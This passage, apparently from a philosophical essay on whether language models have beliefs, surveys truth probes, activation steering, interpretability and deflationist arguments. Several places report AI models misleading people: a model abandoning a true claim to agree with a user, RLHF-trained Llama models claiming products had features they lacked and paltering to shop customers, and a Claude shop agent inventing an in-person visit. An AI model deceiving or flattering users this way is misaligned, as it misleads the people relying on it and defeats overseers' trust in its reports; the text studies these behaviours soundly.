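So researchers need more than a successful probe to show that a model represents something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board, but it learned to continue the lists with legal moves, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them.

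Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed the strictest definition, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if it makes *p* certain, given suitable background conditions. Other definitions require only that the state make *p* more probable, and Othello-GPT's activations easily meet that standard. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time.

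The philosopher Jerry Fodor required representations to have effects. Othello-GPT's activations might only preserve the list of moves, in which case a probe that had learned the rules could reconstruct the board even though the network never did. To rule this out, researchers change the activations and check how the network's predictions respond. Suppose, for simplicity, that one number is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. The researchers give the network a game in which the square is black, change the 1 to −1 partway through the computation, and look at which moves the network now predicts. When Li and colleagues made changes of this kind, Othello-GPT's predictions shifted to fit the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. Its choice of move therefore depends on the state that the probe reads.

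Fodor also required a representation to affect behaviour as ordinary reasoning would. A player who thinks a square holds a white disc works out which discs she can trap, and Othello-GPT's response to altered boards looks similar. But Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge research suggesting that the model uses thousands of narrow rules, rather than a few general principles, to get from the board to a move. They also note that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, which permits some sequences and forbids others, so mastering them may not show that a model can reason about physical things.

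Structural theories require the relations between a system's inner states to mirror the relations between the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss an experiment in which researchers showed GPT-3 some shades of red with their numerical colour codes, and the model could then predict the codes for shades of blue. This suggests that it had learned how the colours are related and needed only to connect them to the codes. The researchers also tried rotated versions of the colour scale to check that the model had not memorised the codes.

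The last condition concerns a state's history. Teleosemantic theories hold that what a state represents depends on what it was selected to do. Toads have a state that responds to small, dark, moving objects and that helped their ancestors catch flies. If the state occurs when no such object is there, it has failed to do what it evolved to do, and this failure makes the representation false. An account of false belief needs an explanation of this kind because, on Dretske's strict definition, no state can carry the information that *p* when *p* is false.

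Training resembles natural selection because it keeps changes to the weights that improve prediction, and tracking the board helps Othello-GPT predict legal moves. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts weights in a helpful direction. But in a model trained on human writing, a state that tracked what people say about knuckles would have helped to predict the text at least as well as one that tracked the truth, so it is unclear which of the two training selected.

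A model could meet all five conditions and still not believe what it represents. Someone can represent the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis while doubting it or supposing it for the sake of argument. Goldstein and Levinstein add that belief requires dispositions to act as well as representations, and they find the evidence that models have such dispositions inconclusive.

### Four standards for a belief

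Herrmann and Levinstein look for a mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to work out what to write. They propose four standards for it, which a state can meet to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should know, such as the capital of France. A state that was right about such facts only half the time would not qualify as a belief, because it could not help explain why the model performs so well. Accuracy doesn't rule out false beliefs. Researchers first use settled facts to find the state, and can then use the state to discover what else the model takes to be true, including where it is wrong. This resembles the principle of charity, which also starts from obvious truths.

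Coherence requires the state to follow logic and not depend on wording. The state would be incoherent if it represented both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true, or if it assigned different truth values to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that works for two sentences separately must also work when "and" joins them.

Uniformity requires the same way of reading the state to work for every subject. A direction that separated truths from falsehoods about numbers but not about cities would fail this requirement, as would one that pointed the opposite way for cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they want uniformity partly because it would let researchers read a model's beliefs on subjects where the researchers don't know the answer. A model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would still have beliefs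 in some sense, though no single state would represent them.

The use standard requires the state to guide what the model writes in the way that a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain, and researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" is marked as false. If the model then recommends holding a newspaper overhead, that is evidence of use. If its advice stays the same however they alter the state, the state fails the standard. This standard is the hardest to test because what someone does with a belief depends on their aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs, but they would write very different things.

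### Early truth probes

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model made by Meta, using 6,084 statements about six subjects. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the work on a larger model, and their probes were 81 to 83 percent accurate on scientific facts. Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, worse than guessing, when they tested probes on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". After they retrained the probes on the original versions of the same facts and on negated sentences about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

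The probes had evidently learned something that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not in others. Similarly, an image classifier may learn to recognise the ground instead of the animal if every cow in its training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. More varied examples help only up to a point, because researchers can label only statements whose truth they are sure of. Nearly all of these are also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to scientists, so a probe that had learned any of these properties instead of truth would still score well.

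Burns and colleagues (2022) had tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method uses pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trains a probe to give them figures *p*(*x*⁺) and *p*(*x*⁻) that make the following sum as small as possible:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is small when the probe's probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second is small when one of the two probabilities is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 for everything. Burns and colleagues' probes often reached over 80 percent accuracy, slightly better than the models' own answers, which suggested that a model could represent a statement as true while outputting that it is false.

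However, a probe can score almost perfectly on this measure without detecting truth. If it gives 0.99 to every affirmative sentence and 0.01 to every negated one, the sum is 0.0001, even though "The earth is flat" gets 0.99. Levinstein and Herrmann found roughly this when they tried the method. At the last layer, the average figure was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although about half of each group were true. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent. Adding more logical constraints would not solve the problem, because the probability that a claim is "true and commonly believed" and the probability that it isn't also add up to 1.

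### Do models know more than they show?

Later probes worked better. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tried to detect errors in the answers of four models, all versions of Mistral or Llama 3. They read the activations at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one version of Mistral on general-knowledge questions, the probe scored 0.85, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.

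Orgad and colleagues also report that a model's activations can be used to identify the correct answer even when the model consistently gives a wrong one. Representationalists want this kind of evidence, but a probe trained to detect errors may partly detect hard questions. On the same questions, a probe that read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything, already scored 0.76. A model could represent that it is likely to get a question wrong without having a belief about the right answer.

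The probes also transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct notions of truth. This counts against uniformity, and it might also mean that a model's beliefs are partitioned.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) partly explains the trouble with negation. Probes trained on simple factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onwards. When the statements were negated, probes from layers 4 to 10 were wrong about nearly all of them, but probes from the middle layers did well. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between "Paris", "capital" and "France" before the model has processed "not". But Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, so probing too early can't explain what went wrong in their experiments.

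The evidence about use is more troubling. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) separates a general truth direction from domain-specific ones, then pushes a model's activations along each. Most of the domain-specific directions made the model more truthful, though the average improvement was small. The general direction made it less truthful, and the sycophancy direction reduced truthfulness even more. So the direction that best satisfies uniformity may do badly on use.

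### Reading a state and changing it

A probe can work even if pushing the model's activations along the probe's direction has little effect, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Suppose that activations consist of two numbers that vary independently, and that each is on average one unit higher for true statements than for false ones. Suppose the second number also has four times the variance of the first, for reasons unrelated to truth. A probe should then give the second number a quarter of the weight of the first, because it is a noisier sign of truth. But the obvious way to make the rest of the model process a false statement as if it were true is to raise both numbers equally.

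Sadeghi and Becker compared directions between these two extremes, using the formula

*w* ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, Σ describes how much activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, when λ is 0 the weights are 1 and ¼. As λ grows, the formula takes less account of the noise and the weights become equal. In three recent models, they pushed along each direction just hard enough to have the same small effect on unrelated text. The best direction for detecting truthfulness was never the best for changing it, and steering worked better closer to Δμ.

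The models may still represent truth, since the two directions differ in the example even though truth affects both numbers. So researchers have to test separately whether a model uses the information a probe finds, and a failed intervention along the probe's direction is weak evidence that it doesn't.

Sadeghi and Becker also separated kinds of error by asking the models 4,000 factual questions and recording, for each, a main answer made of the most probable tokens and five samples made partly at random. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and at most two samples repeated the main answer, and confident if at least four did. When they pushed the models towards "unknown", the share of questions the models declined to answer rose by 18 to 44 percentage points for uncertain errors, but only by 2 to 5 points for confident ones. Confident errors look more like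 false beliefs and uncertain ones more like guesses. Where a correct answer had appeared among the samples, the push rarely made the model give it, so expressing doubt seems to be separate from recovering the truth.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes another experiment, which is closer to the knuckle question because it also concerns cause and effect. It asks models whether one thing causes another and then whether the second causes the first, and compares a probe's output with the model's yes-or-no answer on the same run. It argues that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers. The researchers also trained the probe on shuffled labels to check that it wasn't just good at fitting any pattern.

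### Chalmers's programme

Even a perfect truth probe would reveal only part of a model's mind, if it has one. Chalmers proposes a broader programme, propositional interpretability, which explains a system's behaviour in terms of its attitudes to propositions, including beliefs, goals, credences and suppositions. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

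A log of a model's active concepts would not be enough to identify its beliefs. If we knew only that "knuckles" and "arthritis" were active, we could not tell whether the model thought that cracking knuckles causes arthritis or that it doesn't. We would also need to know its attitude toward that claim, since merely aiming to say that cracking knuckles causes arthritis is different from believing it.

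Chalmers thinks no current method comes close to this. Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, using cases where they already know the truth. Others have altered a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when completing "Rome has a tower called". The alteration therefore affects more than a single memorised sentence, but not everything that a change in belief should affect.

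Other methods find recurring features in activations without using labels. One such feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, but most seem to represent concepts rather than whole claims. A model's written reasoning contains whole claims, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two newer methods. Researchers used one to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku combines separately stored facts to answer a question. The other trains a language model to answer questions about activations in ordinary English, so researchers don't need a new probe for each question, though its answers also need checking.

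The states in such a log, like Chalmers's quasi-beliefs, need not be beliefs in the full sense. Chalmers says that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

### The objection from behaviour

Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede, in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that probes can't distinguish belief from similar states. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described as treating something as true for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. A barrister may accept in court that her client is innocent while privately doubting it. Acceptance could guide a model's answers, cover many subjects and be fairly coherent, and so do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. To tell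 them apart, researchers have to change the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does.

Friedman and Duede draw a comparison with research on electric fish, which sense objects through the electric fields they produce. Scientists had studied the fish's responses using signals that covered the whole fish. They did not realise that prey produces much narrower signals until they watched the fish hunt. When they used such signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

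This is a good objection to anyone who trains a probe on a list of facts and claims that it detects beliefs, but it is less damaging to representationalism itself. Researchers can run a probe while they vary the stakes, and Friedman and Duede accept that studying mechanisms may produce important results. The fish example even helps representationalists, because the mechanism was already inside the fish and scientists found it by watching them hunt. A representationalist can agree that we need behaviour to identify a belief and still deny that the belief consists in behaviour.

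### What the view makes of the knuckle case

For a representationalist, the probe's reading could be the most important evidence in the knuckle case, if the probe is reliable. The true answer, that cracking does not cause arthritis, contains a negation and the false one does not, so a probe with the old weakness in handling negation could easily misread them. The probe should also classify "cracking your knuckles is harmless" as true, and correctly classify negated statements on other topics. Researchers would also need to check that it wasn't detecting what most doctors say, since a model could represent the medical consensus but accept the contrary view of the user's doctor.

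They could then test whether the model uses the state by altering it in the second conversation so that it marks "cracking is harmless" as false. Suppose that, after agreeing with the user, the model still writes an encyclopedia entry saying that cracking is harmless if the state is left alone, but writes one blaming cracking for arthritis if the state is altered. That would be good evidence that the state acts as a belief, and that something else, such as a tendency to agree, produced the answer to the user. If the change affected nothing the model wrote, the probe's reading would be accurate, like the forecasts based on the uncle's advice, but the state it read would not be a belief of the model's.

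Chalmers's distinction between standing beliefs and current judgements complicates this. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when she is asleep, but she makes that judgement only when the matter comes up. He suggests that in a neural network, the weights would encode standing beliefs and the activations would encode current judgements. The weights are the same in both conversations, so any belief about knuckles they store is present in both, but the user's remark about her doctor could still change what the model judges as it answers. Chalmers treats a stable wrong answer as a sign of false belief, but thinks answers that depend on the prompt suggest different judgements at different times.

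The verdict therefore depends on what researchers find. If a state that meets the four standards still marks the claim about arthritis as false while the model asserts it, the model believes the truth and misreports its belief. Whether it is also lying depends on whether it intends to say what it believes is false. If the state changes along with the answer, the model's belief has changed, at least for the moment. If no state in the model comes close to meeting the standards, Herrmann and Levinstein think there would be little point in attributing beliefs to it.

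## The case that language models have no beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether a given model has beliefs as an experimental question. Other philosophers think experiments are unnecessary because a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have beliefs. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) uses "deflationist" for someone who holds that every attribution of mental states to language models is a mistake, and "inflationist" for someone who holds that at least some are correct.

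Grzankowski and colleagues put the burden of proof on the deflationist. They borrow an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which a woman has exchanged letters with a pen-pal all her life. She has never seen him, but his letters leave her in no doubt that he has a mind. If a machine wrote equally good letters, it would be arbitrary to deny it a mind just because it was a machine. Developers train language models on exactly the kind of writing that would convince us, which weakens the comparison. Still, a deflationist needs to give a reason for distrusting the appearance of a mind, and at least four are worth taking seriously.

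### Checking words against the world

*Talking about Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, 2024) compares a person, Bob, with BOT, a simple chatbot. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. He says he thinks it's Burundi, and BOT gives the same answer. Shanahan thinks that only Bob knows the answer in the full sense, because Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or go himself, and he can change his mind. BOT can only continue the text. Its network estimates which words are likely to follow the question, and it does the same for a question about where Frodo went after the ring was destroyed, although one answer concerns the real world and the other a novel.

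Shanahan's first premise is that something can have beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them in light of evidence from that world. This is a condition for having any beliefs at all, so Bob can hold his belief about Burundi without ever having checked it. Shanahan's second premise is that neither a bare language model (the network on its own) nor a simple chatbot built on one can revise beliefs in this way. A bare model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system.

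In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that his concern is how we should use words. He rejects some readers' interpretation that he meant a model can't have beliefs because it "just" predicts the next token. The word "belief" ordinarily applies to creatures that find things out and act differently as a result. If someone asks whether a pot is full of water, a person can walk over, look inside and report back, which a simple chatbot can't do. Shanahan doesn't mind a colleague remarking that ChatGPT "thinks" she wrote some paper, but he objects to using the word in its full sense without caveats.

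Some people argue that a language model has no beliefs because it only predicts tokens. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, call this the "Just an X" fallacy. Henry Shevlin explains what is wrong with the argument in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description. We can describe how people detect temperature as a task (finding out whether it is too hot or too cold), as a procedure (comparing signals from warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive cells) or as the activity of particular nerves. All three descriptions can be true at once. In the same way, a complete account of a model as a predictor of tokens leaves open whether it also has beliefs.

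Shanahan's own argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies to fewer systems every year. He thinks it becomes more appropriate to speak of belief as developers add image input, then tools such as web search and code execution, and finally a body in a real or simulated world. By early 2026, according to Shevlin, ordinary assistants were analysing users' pictures, searching the web and operating other software.

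These additions don't all help equally. An assistant that looks up studies of knuckle-cracking and corrects its answer is responding to evidence, but that evidence is more human writing. Pictures are more direct evidence, though Shanahan warns that a model may call something a dog because it has detected a kennel. Running code may come closest to checking a claim directly. When an agent runs a program it wrote and the program crashes, the result doesn't depend on what anyone has said about the program. An agent that then withdraws its claim that the program works has met Shanahan's condition, at least on that subject.

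However, what such an agent learns is often short-lived. Shevlin notes that many beliefs models acquire from users last only for one conversation or stay within one user's account. Contact with the world doesn't reliably correct a model's statements either. Anthropic once had a copy of its model Claude run a small vending-machine business in its offices. The copy claimed to have visited an address in person and planned to deliver goods in a blue blazer and a red tie.

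Shanahan's condition also applies to the whole system rather than to the network inside it. The same network could therefore be part of a believer when its search tool is on but not when the tool is off. A representationalist would find this strange, because a person keeps her beliefs when locked in a dark room. Shanahan can accept it more easily, since he is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate.

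Cappelen and Dever think language models don't need better tools or bodies to have beliefs. They defend the Whole Hog Thesis, on which systems like ChatGPT already have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, but they leave consciousness aside. They describe much of the opposition as "Games of Lacks", in which a critic names something models lack, such as a body, and declares it necessary for thought. Cappelen and Dever reply either that models do have it or that thought doesn't require it, often by comparing models with people whose abilities differ. For example, a woman who can neither see nor walk can't inspect the pot, but nobody would say she has no beliefs. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticises the Whole Hog Thesis but agrees that traditional philosophy has built-in assumptions about human beings.

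This kind of comparison is a good reply to the claim that belief requires a body or a particular sense. It is weaker against the claim that belief requires some way of finding out what is true, because the woman can touch the pot if someone brings it to her, or ask what is in it and judge whether to trust the answer.

### A state that ought to be true

Someone who believes that the bank is closed is mistaken if it is open, but someone who only imagines that it is closed is not. Many philosophers conclude that truth is a standard for belief in a way that it isn't for imagination, and that a state to which this standard didn't apply would not be a belief. If the standard applies to nothing in a language model, then models have no beliefs, however often their outputs are true.

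Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, examines how much this argument depends on one's view of belief, and distinguishes three kinds of view. On the first, there are no norms of belief. On the second, which she calls mere constitutivism, belief involves a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense, perhaps as the rules of chess define a bishop's move without obliging anyone to play. On the third, normativism, belief involves a norm in some stronger sense. She argues that if either of the last two is correct, language models can't have beliefs or intentions because of how they are built.

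The way developers train models offers some support for this. Pretraining rewards a network only for predicting text, so if people usually write that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a network that continues the sentence that way has succeeded by that standard, even though the claim is false. Post-training rewards accuracy to some extent, and users expect it, but a deflationist can say that accuracy is the standard developers and users set for the product, just as passengers expect a timetable to be accurate without thinking it has beliefs.

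Whether normativism rules out beliefs in language models depends partly on where the norm comes from. Schnurr (2017), in an Oxford doctoral thesis critical of normativism, discusses four versions of the view. In teleo-functionalism, the norm comes from a state's function. Training could give a model's states functions, though perhaps not the function of tracking truth. In intentional teleologism, the norm comes from the believer's own aim of getting things right, so this version excludes models only if they have no such aim. The other two versions locate the norm in the state of belief itself or in our concept of belief. They say less about what brings a person's states under the norm, so it is less clear why a model's states could not fall under it.

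One can also reject the norm altogether. Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts that there are things we ought and ought not to believe, but argues that these prescriptions always come from more general values, such as moral or personal ones. A pharmacist ought to get the dose right because a patient could come to harm. If Papineau is right, belief has no special standard, so we can't deny that models have beliefs on the grounds that they aren't subject to one. His argument gives no reason to think that they do have beliefs.

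Animals pose a further difficulty for the argument. A dog that waits by the door at six o'clock seems to believe that its owner is about to come home, though it has presumably never accepted truth as a standard for its beliefs. If that standard applies to the dog anyway, a deflationist has to explain why it can't apply to a model in the same way. She could point to the functions that evolution gave the dog's brain, but then the argument depends on whether training can supply functions too, and it no longer rules out beliefs in models from the start.

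### Indifference to truth

In *On Bullshit* (1986), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They called bullshit "soft" if the speaker is merely indifferent to truth and "hard" if the speaker also means to mislead people about his aims.

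A deflationist can argue that language models have no beliefs by claiming that an assertion expresses a belief only if the speaker's regard for truth helped produce it, and that no regard for truth helps produce a model's assertions. Even if both premises are right, they show only that the model's assertions express no beliefs. A car salesman who says whatever will sell the car may still know that its brakes are bad. To show that the model has no beliefs, the deflationist must add that, unlike the salesman, it has no internal states that are sensitive to truth. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu take something like this position. They attribute a model's bullshit to its designers' intentions and deny that the model has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

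Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, do the opposite. They attribute "effective" beliefs to models and measure how far a model's assertions depend on them. For each statement they ask the model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability *p* that it gives to the statement's being true as its belief. They then record whether the model, in its ordinary answer, claims that the statement is true (1) or false (0). Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two:

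*r* = ((μ₁ − μ₀)/σ) × √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average values of *p* for the statements the model asserts and those it denies, σ is the standard deviation of *p*, and *q* is the share of statements it asserts. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, *r* is (0.8/0.4) × 0.5 = 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, *r* is −1 and the index is still 0, because a consistent liar's words depend on her beliefs as much as an honest person's do. If it asserts one likely and one unlikely statement and denies the other two, *r* is 0 and the index is 1.

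The main experiment is set in an imaginary online shop. A customer can see prices but not features, and asks an assistant to help find a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant's private information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that the product lacked it, or left the matter open. Another language model then classified what the assistant claimed. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of post-training based on people's ratings. In this case, the training rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

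After this training, the rate at which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent when it had no information, and from 11.8 to 67.9 percent when it had information that the product lacked the feature. The association between what the model had been shown and what it claimed, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269, and the Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. More than 80 percent of the answers after training received the top rating for satisfaction.

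These are small, old models, and their training rewarded the same thing that makes a salesman dishonest, so we can infer little about current assistants from the percentages. But the percentages count against the idea that language models are indifferent to truth by nature, because the same model's claims followed its information fairly closely before the extra training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. If the multiple-choice answers reveal what the model believes, it resembles the salesman who knows about the brakes. But a token's probability may not be a credence, in which case the index only compares two kinds of output and isn't evidence about belief either way.

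The training also increased paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. The estimated harm of paltering to customers nearly doubled. A system probably could not palter regularly without some sensitivity to which statements are true. The evidence on paltering is weaker than the figures about features, because a language model did the labelling and people given the same task barely agreed with one another. But when at least 80 percent of them agreed, the model's labels always matched theirs.

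A model's careless errors are also weaker evidence of indifference than they seem. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that an error is evidence against an ability only if lacking the ability is the best explanation of the error. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry", but they may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", which would make the mistake more like poor eyesight than poor reasoning. People make systematic errors too. After studying a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often confidently remember that it also contained "sleep". Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, without noticing that it was Noah. Some hallucinations look similar, since the model presents as fact something closely associated with the subject. We do not conclude from the human errors that people have no beliefs about what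 they read.

A regard for truth can arise because it helps with something else. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who care about truth. So a deflationist can't rule out a regard for truth in language models just because their training rewards likely text. Whether a particular model has developed one is a question for the tests that Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

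### Speaking in character

When an actor playing a flat-earther declares that the Earth is flat, we learn nothing about the actor's own views. If everything an assistant says belongs to a part that the model is playing, then we can't infer what the model believes from its falsehoods, and perhaps it believes nothing. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds proposed in 2023 that we describe chatbots as playing roles, so that we can use words like "belief" and "goal" to understand them without mistaking them for people. They were cautious about what, if anything, lies behind the role. Shevlin uses "mere roleplay" for the stronger view that models have no mental states and that attributing such states to them is a useful pretence. This view is a form of fictionalism, on which we can say that the model believes cracking knuckles is harmless, much as we say that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street.

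In the knuckle case, a fictionalist could say that the prompt led the model to play a different character. It played a well-informed assistant in the first conversation and a deferential one in the second, and each character was consistent. Fictionalism is most convincing when applied to models' statements about themselves. A user of the companionship app Replika published transcripts in which his AI partner, "Celeste", claimed to have visual, auditory and tactile sensations. Human writing is full of people describing what they feel, so a model trained on it would produce such claims whether or not they were true, and supposing that Celeste had the sensations does not help to explain them.

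That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to beliefs about other things. The way people talk about themselves explains why a model writes "I believe", but not why it gives the same answer about the capital of France in many settings and draws the right conclusions from it.

Shevlin also objects that role-play normally requires someone to play the role. We can predict what a character in an improvised play will do because an actor with real beliefs and intentions is working out what the character would do. If there is no one behind the assistant, something else must explain why treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour so well. A fictionalist might compare its behaviour to the result of the Surrealist game exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a drawing or sentence while seeing only a fragment of what came before. The result can make sense although no one is its author.

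Shevlin thinks this comparison suits early models and base models, which drift between voices, better than current assistants, which keep a stable character while they take in new information, use other software and even work with other models. A program could predict what a politician will say next without sharing his opinions, but it would need a lot of information about him and his subject, and would have to use it appropriately. If this information guides the model's performance, it is at least a candidate for being the model's own belief.

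Shevlin suggests treating models as minimal cognitive agents, which may have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps little else. He distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, which require a particular mechanism, from "shallow" ones, which don't. Mental imagery is fairly deep. Some people report having no mental images but can still work out how an object would look if it were rotated, and we say that they manage without imagery, not that they have an unusual kind of it. Belief seems shallower, since we attribute it to people mostly based on lasting patterns in their behavior. Grzankowski and colleagues take a similar position, in that they would attribute beliefs and desires to models by undemanding criteria but are much more cautious about consciousness.

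Shevlin accepts that some theories of belief would exclude models. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, for instance, hold that contrary evidence puts a believer in an unpleasant state, and that beliefs tend to grow stronger over time if left alone. Models are unlikely to have beliefs in that sense. But Shevlin compares this to defining vision by the light-sensitive cells of vertebrates. Insects' cells work differently, so the definition wouldn't suit someone studying vision across animals. He thinks there may be a broader kind of state that includes both human beliefs and whatever guides a model's answers. States would fit this kind to different degrees, depending on how well they respond to evidence, how widely they combine with other states and how much feeling goes with them. A chess computer's "beliefs" would score low because they concern only chess.

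The proposal is still a conjecture, because no one has shown that human beliefs and model states have enough in common to form such a kind. But it does change the dispute. Deflationists who claim only that models lack beliefs exactly like ours are probably right, and most inflationists would agree.

### What a system without beliefs can get wrong

If one of these arguments succeeds and models have no beliefs, a model that asserts that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis is like a timetable that lists a nine o'clock train at ten. The timetable's printer may have been careless or dishonest, but nobody would accuse the timetable of lying. A model without beliefs can likewise be inaccurate, unreliable or badly designed, but it can't lie, because it has no belief for its statement to contradict. Where *The MASK Benchmark* records a lie, a deflationist would say only that the model gives one answer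 to a neutral question and a different one under pressure.

A model without beliefs also could not be irrational, since akrasia and wishful thinking both require beliefs. If it gave two contradictory answers, that would be a fault, as when two clocks show different times, but it would not be irrationality.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further. They argue that a model's outputs could have literal meanings only if certain intentions lay behind them, and that models can't plausibly have these intentions. If they are right, the sentence about arthritis isn't even false when a model produces it, although any reader will take it to mean what it would if a person had written it. This makes it harder to say what went wrong when someone relies on it, since we would ordinarily say that the model told her something untrue.

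Deflationists can still hold people responsible for a model's falsehoods. A user who follows a model's medical advice takes it as real advice, not fiction, and if the model can't have deceived her, the blame falls on whoever trained it to please her or sold it as trustworthy. Shevlin expects that courts will nevertheless have to decide whether a model engaged in deliberate deceit. He thinks they should look for stable patterns of behaviour across many contexts, as we do when judging one another, instead of waiting for philosophers to agree about what belief is.

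## Can there be belief without desire?

Several of the verdicts on the knuckle case imply that the model has a desire as well as a belief. For instance, if it believed the truth but said the opposite, it presumably did so out of something like a wish to agree with the user. These verdicts are wrong if language models have no desires. On many theories, belief is defined partly by its connection with desire, so a system without desires would have no beliefs either.

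### Why belief might need desire

Suppose a woman leaves home without an umbrella on a rainy morning. She may think it is dry outside and want to stay dry, or she may know it is raining and want to get wet. Knowing what she believes about the rain does not let us predict whether she will take an umbrella unless we also know what she wants.

In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker turned this observation into a definition, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote. On his account, someone believes *P* if she is disposed to do what would tend to get her what she wants if *P* and her other beliefs were true. She desires *P* if she is disposed to do what would tend to make *P* true if her beliefs were true. Stalnaker defines belief and desire together, much as one might explain "buyer" and "seller" by describing a sale, so the definition isn't circular in a damaging way even though each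 half mentions the other.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, had already used the connection to measure credence in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that the eastern road probably leads to her village. She could cross a field to ask a farmer, and the surer she is of the road, the less far she will walk to ask. Let *r* be the utility of taking the right road, where utility is a number for how much she wants an outcome. Let *w* be the utility of taking the wrong one, *p* her credence that the eastern road is right, and *c* the cost of the longest detour she would accept. At that distance she is indifferent between asking and simply setting off, so

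*r* − *c* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*w*, which gives *p* = 1 − *c*/(*r* − *w*).

If *r* is 10, *w* is 2 and *c* is 2, her credence is 0.75. But if she doesn't care where she ends up, *r* equals *w* and the formula divides by zero. She won't go out of her way at all to ask, whether she is certain of the road or has no idea.

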